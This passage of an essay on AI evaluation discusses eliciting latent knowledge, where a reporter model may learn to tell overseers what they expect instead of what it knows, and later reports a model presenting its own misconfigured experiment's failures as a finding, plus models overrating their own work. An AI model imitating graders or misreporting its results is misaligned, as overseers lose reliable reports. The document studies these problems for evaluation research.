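A similar vault is the standard example in research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A planning program chooses actions that lead to good-looking pictures, and some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model's internal state may represent the tampering, because this helps it predict the pictures, even though the pictures don't show it.

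The problem is to get this information out. Developers could train a second model, called a reporter, which receives the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can reward correct answers only in cases where people know what is correct. At least two very different reporters would do well in those cases:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and reports it.
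- The human simulator works out what the cameras will show, and answers as a person who saw those pictures would.

| What happens | Can people tell from the pictures? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the cameras show it | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The diamond goes and the cameras show an empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| The diamond goes but the cameras still show it | No | "No" | "Yes" |

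The training data contain cases like the first two rows, where neither reporter makes errors. A held-out test doesn't distinguish the reporters either, because people must be able to label its cases too. Jayabahu's conversations with allies are similar, since the truth and the expected answer never differ in them.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 cases and tampering fools them in 100, the direct translator's answers will conflict with those 100 labels, while the human simulator's answers will match all 10,000.

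The example makes translation look easier than it may be, because everyone knows what a diamond is. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions, says the problem seems particularly hard when the AI's model of the world is severely different from a person's. A predictor might use concepts that don't correspond neatly to "diamond" or "vault", in which case developers would also face de Blanc's translation problem.

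### Proposed answers and a proof

ARC tests ideas by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" look for a situation in which it would fail. One proposal in ARC's *ELK prize results* is to reward variety in a reporter's answers. The direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera, so its answers should vary more. The breaker replies that a reporter could earn the same reward by varying its answers at random.

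Another idea is to train many reporters and investigate whenever one disagrees with the rest. This would help if at least one learned to translate directly. But all of them might learn to simulate people, and a reporter that raises false alarms would make every plan look suspicious. Adding cameras and other sensors makes tampering harder to hide, but a human simulator could learn to predict what a person would conclude from all the sensor data.

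Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be wrong. The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour and does not favour any one of the systems that do equally well on the training data. If the people or programs that grade the answers are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, such training may produce a system that imitates the graders.

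One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly. The model might learn to recognise correct code, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where she would most want help.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty about a system's honesty but doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. Real training methods tend to produce some solutions more readily than others. If translating directly takes less computation than predicting a person's beliefs, training might favour honesty, but for a predictor with very unfamiliar concepts the reverse could be true. The theorem also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address the translation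 problem that worried de Blanc.

Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on evidence from inside the model, and their theorem would not cover this kind of training. A direct translator and a human simulator compute their answers differently, so their internal states might distinguish them. But developers would probably need a probe to read those states, and they would have to train it on cases they can check. Jayabahu's probe worked on conversations with rivals only after it was trained on such conversations in which the researcher knew the truth. In the vault, the equivalent would be known examples of tampering, such as staged thefts. A probe trained on these might detect tampering in general, or only the kinds that people can think of.

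*Is ELK enough?* argues that with some plausible predictors, even a perfect direct translator would answer "yes" regardless of where the diamond was. This could happen if a predictor trained only on pictures had no internal state that depended on the diamond's position once a photograph covered the camera. The translator would report everything the predictor had worked out, but the owner would still have to open the vault to find out whether the diamond was there.

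## Testing with evidence from outside the dataset

In a hospital or an office, the equivalent of opening the vault is to go back to real cases and check them without relying on the records that trained the model. This takes five steps, which can expose different losses:

| Step | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| List the real cases the system will meet, without using the dataset | Cases that never entered the dataset, and situations that fit none of its categories |
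| Draw a sample from that list | Shortcuts, and a changed mix of cases |
| Measure the outcome without relying on the recorded label | Labels that differ from the outcome of interest, and errors caused by a faulty instrument |
| Run the system with the people who will use it | Facts that users leave out, and answers that they misread or ignore |
| Examine the failures by hand | The cause of each failure, including unrecorded variables |

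Few studies carry out all five, so the best evidence for each step comes from a different field.

### Listing the cases

A hospital testing a sepsis model could start with its register of admissions, then look for septic patients on the laboratory's list of positive blood cultures and on death certificates. If a patient appears in one of these records but not in the dataset, the hospital can find out why.

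A second list also helps to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose the dataset contains 400 septic patients, a second list contains 300, and 240 are on both. The dataset then covers 80% of the patients on the second list. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, it also covers about 80% of all septic patients, so the total is

N ≈ 400 × 300 / 240 = 500.

The dataset is therefore missing about 100 septic patients. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count wild animals. It estimates the share of cases that are missing, which can't be done from the dataset alone. The estimate will be too low if the sickest patients tend to be on both lists, which seems likely in a hospital.

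The choice of tasks can matter as much as the grading. In autumn 2025, two studies used human judges to assess AI systems' work, with very different results. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compared work by models and people without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, came close to matching people in nearly all the sectors tested. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a test on real freelance projects, in which a panel judged only 2.5% of the best system's work acceptable to a reasonable client.

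The two studies tested different systems and asked their judges different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the tasks probably account for part of the gap. Professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, and models did best where the instructions contained all the necessary context. The freelance projects came from clients and included game development and product design. Both results are too old to show what current systems can do.

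People often choose test cases for convenience. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a trial in which a researcher chose three tasks from his own organisation and acknowledged a heavy bias towards his own work. The trial is useful to him but provides little evidence about his colleagues' jobs.

### Random samples and difficult cases

A random sample from the list shows how often a system fails, but it may not include the cases where failure does the most harm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend writing extra tests for such cases and ranking failures by severity. They point out that, for a self-driving car, misidentifying a can on the road is much less serious than failing to recognise a pedestrian. If one model misidentifies ten objects in 1,000, all of them litter, and another misidentifies five, including a pedestrian, the second is probably more dangerous even though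 it is more accurate.

This idea predates modern machine learning. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Guida and Mauri that proposed testing language software on both a random sample and sentences that express the same meaning in different ways. The two sets need separate scores because the tester chooses how many difficult cases to add, and a combined score would depend on that choice. Searches such as OODSelect can suggest which difficult cases to look for.

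The easiest way to get a new sample is to collect new data for an existing test. *External Validity*, an essay on why models get worse after launch, describes how Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the latter set known as ImageNetV2. Existing models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 15 percent on ImageNetV2, although the labelling hardly differed. The old scores therefore overstated how well the models would do on even very similar photographs.

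The ranking of the models barely changed, as Miller and colleagues later confirmed. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old test images, because the newest models would then probably have lost the most accuracy.

ImageNetV2 kept ImageNet's categories and collection method, so it couldn't reveal problems with either. ObjectNet changed more by varying the settings of its photos, and it revealed differences between D'Amour's 50 classifiers that their standard scores didn't show. Researchers have since used both collections so widely that a good score on them is no longer strong evidence about new conditions, so developers who want such evidence have to collect new images.

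### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test allows one failure. Hoeffding's inequality would require far more, about 184 million trials for a margin of 1 in 10,000.

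Only cases where the failure could have happened count towards n. To show that a sepsis model misses fewer than 1% of septic patients, a hospital needs to test it on 300 septic patients with no misses. At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the four-site study of Epic's model, the hospital would need around 9,000 encounters to find that many.

The trials also have to be independent, so 30,000 scores from only 300 patients may support a limit of 1% instead of 0.01%.

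Thoroughly checking every patient without an alert would be expensive, but checking only patients with alerts would never reveal a missed case. A hospital can instead check a sample from each group and weight the results by group size. Suppose a model raises alerts for 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Specialists examine 300 patients with alerts and find 60 with sepsis, which suggests about 200 cases among all 1,000. They also examine 600 patients without alerts and find six with sepsis, which suggests about 90 cases among the other 9,000. The model therefore caught about 200 of 290 septic patients, or 69%.

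This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only six patients. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed patients is about 33 to 196, so the model's true detection rate could be anywhere from 51% to 86%, even ignoring the uncertainty about the alerts. The hospital could narrow the range by examining more patients without alerts, although most of them will be fine.

### Whether a sepsis model detects illness or suspicion

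*External Validity* uses opinion polls to show how a label can differ from the outcome people care about. A poll records how people say they would vote today, which may differ from how they vote in the election. The election provides a separate measurement. For sepsis, no later event provides such a measurement, and a hospital chart mixes signs of illness with signs of what doctors think.

External validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest matches the AUROC Kamran and colleagues found when they counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the model's use of antibiotics as an input may have contributed to its poor performance, since a prescription already reflects a doctor's suspicion.

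Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on the second version. They first used scores from before a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They then moved the cut-off earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a blood lactate test, which is used to assess suspected sepsis.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before doctors' first order | Median warning before that order, for cases caught (hours) | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
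|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 20% |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. This is good evidence that the second version does more than repeat doctors' decisions. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before Sepsis-3, and the second version beat it at every site.

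The model could still be detecting staff concern that had not yet led to one of those three orders. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's inputs include nursing assessments, procedures and medication. A worried nurse may examine a patient more often before any doctor orders a culture. Shifting the times in the charts, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the kidney model, would help show how much the sepsis model relies on such clues.

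The label is a bigger problem because Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, and Wong and colleagues used the same definition to grade it. Septic patients whose doctors never suspect an infection are therefore mislabeled in both the training data and the test data. The study was external in that its patients were new, but it did not measure the outcome independently of the training label. Trying several definitions of sepsis helps, though definitions that depend on the same charts can share the same gaps.

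The alerts may have affected the labels too. Staff received alerts from the second version during the study, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert could have made a patient more likely to be labeled as having sepsis. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, which suggests that any such effect was small. But staff were receiving alerts from the first version in the earlier period, and those alerts may also have affected the historical rate.

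A hospital could avoid this by running a new model silently, as these hospitals did with the old one, so its scores can't influence anyone. Doctors who haven't seen the scores could then review a random sample of patients after discharge, using later test results and each patient's response to treatment. The hospital could also test blood from a smaller sample of patients whom nobody suspected of having an infection. Even careful reviewers would disagree about some patients, but they could find septic patients whom the Sepsis-3 rule missed.

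### Adding the people who use the system

An accurate alert helps a patient only if somebody responds to it. The table above counts a patient's whole stay as one case, but a nurse has to decide whether to act on each score. Staff would have had to evaluate 69 high scores at Michigan, and 24 at Emory, to find one that came within four hours of sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, which reduces interruptions, and simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert.

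To find out whether alerts save lives, hospitals would need to run a trial in which doctors receive alerts for only a randomly chosen group of patients. About 10% of the septic patients at the four sites died in hospital. A trial would need about 27,000 septic patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate to 9%. At a sepsis rate of 3.3%, that means about 800,000 encounters. A smaller trial could measure an outcome such as time to treatment, but faster treatment is only a proxy for survival.

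Users matter even more with a chatbot, because they supply the record. Suppose people describe the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the chatbot gives correct advice 95% of the time when they do, and people follow correct advice 80% of the time. If the chatbot never helps when the symptom is missing, it leads to the right decision in

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 53%

of cases. A test that gives the chatbot a complete written case measures only the 95%. And if 50% of people would have made the right decision without a chatbot, it has helped just 3% of them. A tester therefore needs a comparison group without the chatbot.

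*ChatBench* (2025) compared chatbots' scores when they answered questions alone with the scores of people and chatbots answering together. A simulated user trained on real conversations predicted the joint scores better than the chatbots' solo scores did. The study used GPT-4o and a small Llama model, which are both now old, so its numbers don't measure how well people do with current chatbots. But even a better chatbot can't take account of a symptom that nobody mentions unless it asks.

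### Why simulated users can't replace real ones

Testing with real users is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 plays people with assigned personalities and hidden goals meant to draw out bad behaviour. This makes it cheap to test every model on the same scenarios, with one conversation of up to six turns in each.

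Another model checked whether repeated conversations covered the objectives of their scenarios. This check can show that the simulated user follows its instructions, but not that people behave the same way. Smith said that simulation in general tests a program against the designers' idea of the world.

*ChatBench* shows how that idea can be wrong. Before training on real conversations, its simulated user failed to reproduce human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do with a chatbot. This error is particularly misleading because testers want to know where people go wrong. After training on conversations about 237 questions, the simulator produced results much closer to those of real users on another 159.

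That improvement depended on having real users first. The 159 questions were also a random sample from the same collection, so this was a held-out test. It shows that the simulator can stand in for similar people asking similar questions. The simulator has no data on frightened parents at three in the morning, who may behave quite differently from volunteers in a study.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) checks simulated users in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o compares a real conversation with a simulated one and picks which is real. The simulation counts as convincing if GPT-4o is right only half the time, but a judge that can't detect the relevant differences would also be right half the time. The second check compares people's ratings of an assistant after real conversations with the ratings it receives after simulated ones. This check is more useful because it concerns the result a developer cares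 about, but it also requires real conversations.

Simulated environments have the same limitation. A simulated street contains only the kinds of pedestrian its designers included. Even small errors in a replica can matter: Singh found that a model that worked well in one simulation failed in a near-copy. Simulation is still the best way to test a model in situations too dangerous or rare to stage, and to repeat a known failure after a repair. But if a model completes 30,000 simulated trials without a failure, the resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate applies only to the simulation.

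### Examining the failures

Software can count failures, but a person often has to work out what caused them. Hutchinson and colleagues found that the 200 papers they reviewed typically included neither error analysis nor concrete examples of a model's behavior. Many common metrics also don't distinguish false alarms from missed cases.

To find the cause of a failure, researchers can give one specialist only the record the model received and have another examine the patient or scene directly. If the first specialist gets the answer right, the record probably contained enough information and the model failed to use it. If only the second does, the record may have left out something important. That second result would be weak evidence on its own, because models can sometimes find information in a record that people can't. Measuring the missing property and retraining the model with it would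 be a firmer test.

Reading a few dozen failures can reveal common causes. If one cause accounts for 10% of failures, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one example, though the reader still has to recognise it. The reader should also check some apparent successes, because a prediction that matches a mistaken label counts as correct.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, research design and short research reports (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee, and made one attempt at each task without help. Human graders judged the results by the same standards they used for human work.

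Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The criteria a model meets may also be the easier ones.

Reading a model's work can reveal errors that an automatic check might miss. For example, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check for a finding and supporting data could have passed the report.

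Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on these tasks. The hand-graded test is much more informative than the index for someone choosing between them for similar work. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so letting them grade the tasks might have hidden some of the failures.

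Eleven tasks are still a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from Epoch's work, a model's failure on all 11 would show only, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds on less than about 24% of such tasks. But they weren't chosen at random, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try and that staff now partly automate. Removing it made sense for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the test a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work AI can already do.

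OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By type of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A manager who relied on the average would trust the agents too little with monitoring and too much with writing that code.

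### Why a second instrument helps

All these methods also record the world in a limited way. A panel of doctors has to write "sepsis" or "no sepsis", and Epoch's graders had a fixed list of criteria. A new test therefore uses another limited representation, but comparing two instruments can reveal the errors of each if those errors differ. Blood tests exposed the errors of pulse oximeters because blood tests don't depend on light passing through skin.

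Suppose three instruments each give a yes-or-no answer and are wrong with probabilities e₁, e₂ and e₃. Assume that their errors are independent of one another and of the true answer. Let c₁₂ be the share of cases on which the first two agree, minus the share on which they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

c₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂),

and the same holds for the other pairs. If each instrument is right more than half the time, these equations give

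1 − 2e₁ = √( c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃ ).

Suppose the first and second instruments agree on 86% of cases, the first and third on 74%, and the second and third on 77%. Then c₁₂ = 0.72, c₁₃ = 0.48 and c₂₃ = 0.54, so 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8. The tester can therefore work out, without knowing any of the true answers, that the first instrument is wrong 10% of the time.

The formula misses errors that two instruments share. Suppose the first instrument is a model and the second is the recorded label, which the model has learned to reproduce perfectly. Both are wrong on the same 10% of cases. A third, independent instrument is wrong on 20% of cases, so it agrees with each of them 74% of the time. The formula then gives the model an error rate of zero instead of 10%, and the third instrument an error rate of 26% instead of 20%.

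A tester can still find many of the model's errors by examining the cases where the third instrument disagrees with it. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 100 errors, and comparing its outputs with the recorded labels exposes none of them. The third instrument has twice the model's error rate and disagrees with the model on 260 cases. The instrument is wrong in 180 of these and the model is wrong in the other 80, so someone who examines all 260 by hand can find 80 of the model's 100 errors.

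With a fourth instrument, a tester can also check the assumption of independence. If all four make independent errors, then

c₁₂ c₃₄ = c₁₃ c₂₄ = c₁₄ c₂₃,

apart from chance variation. If only the first two share errors, the first product will be larger than the others. But the products can still match if all four instruments share the same fault. A chart, a blood test, a panel of doctors and a hospital's death register could all agree and still have no information about a woman who became septic at home and never reached the hospital.
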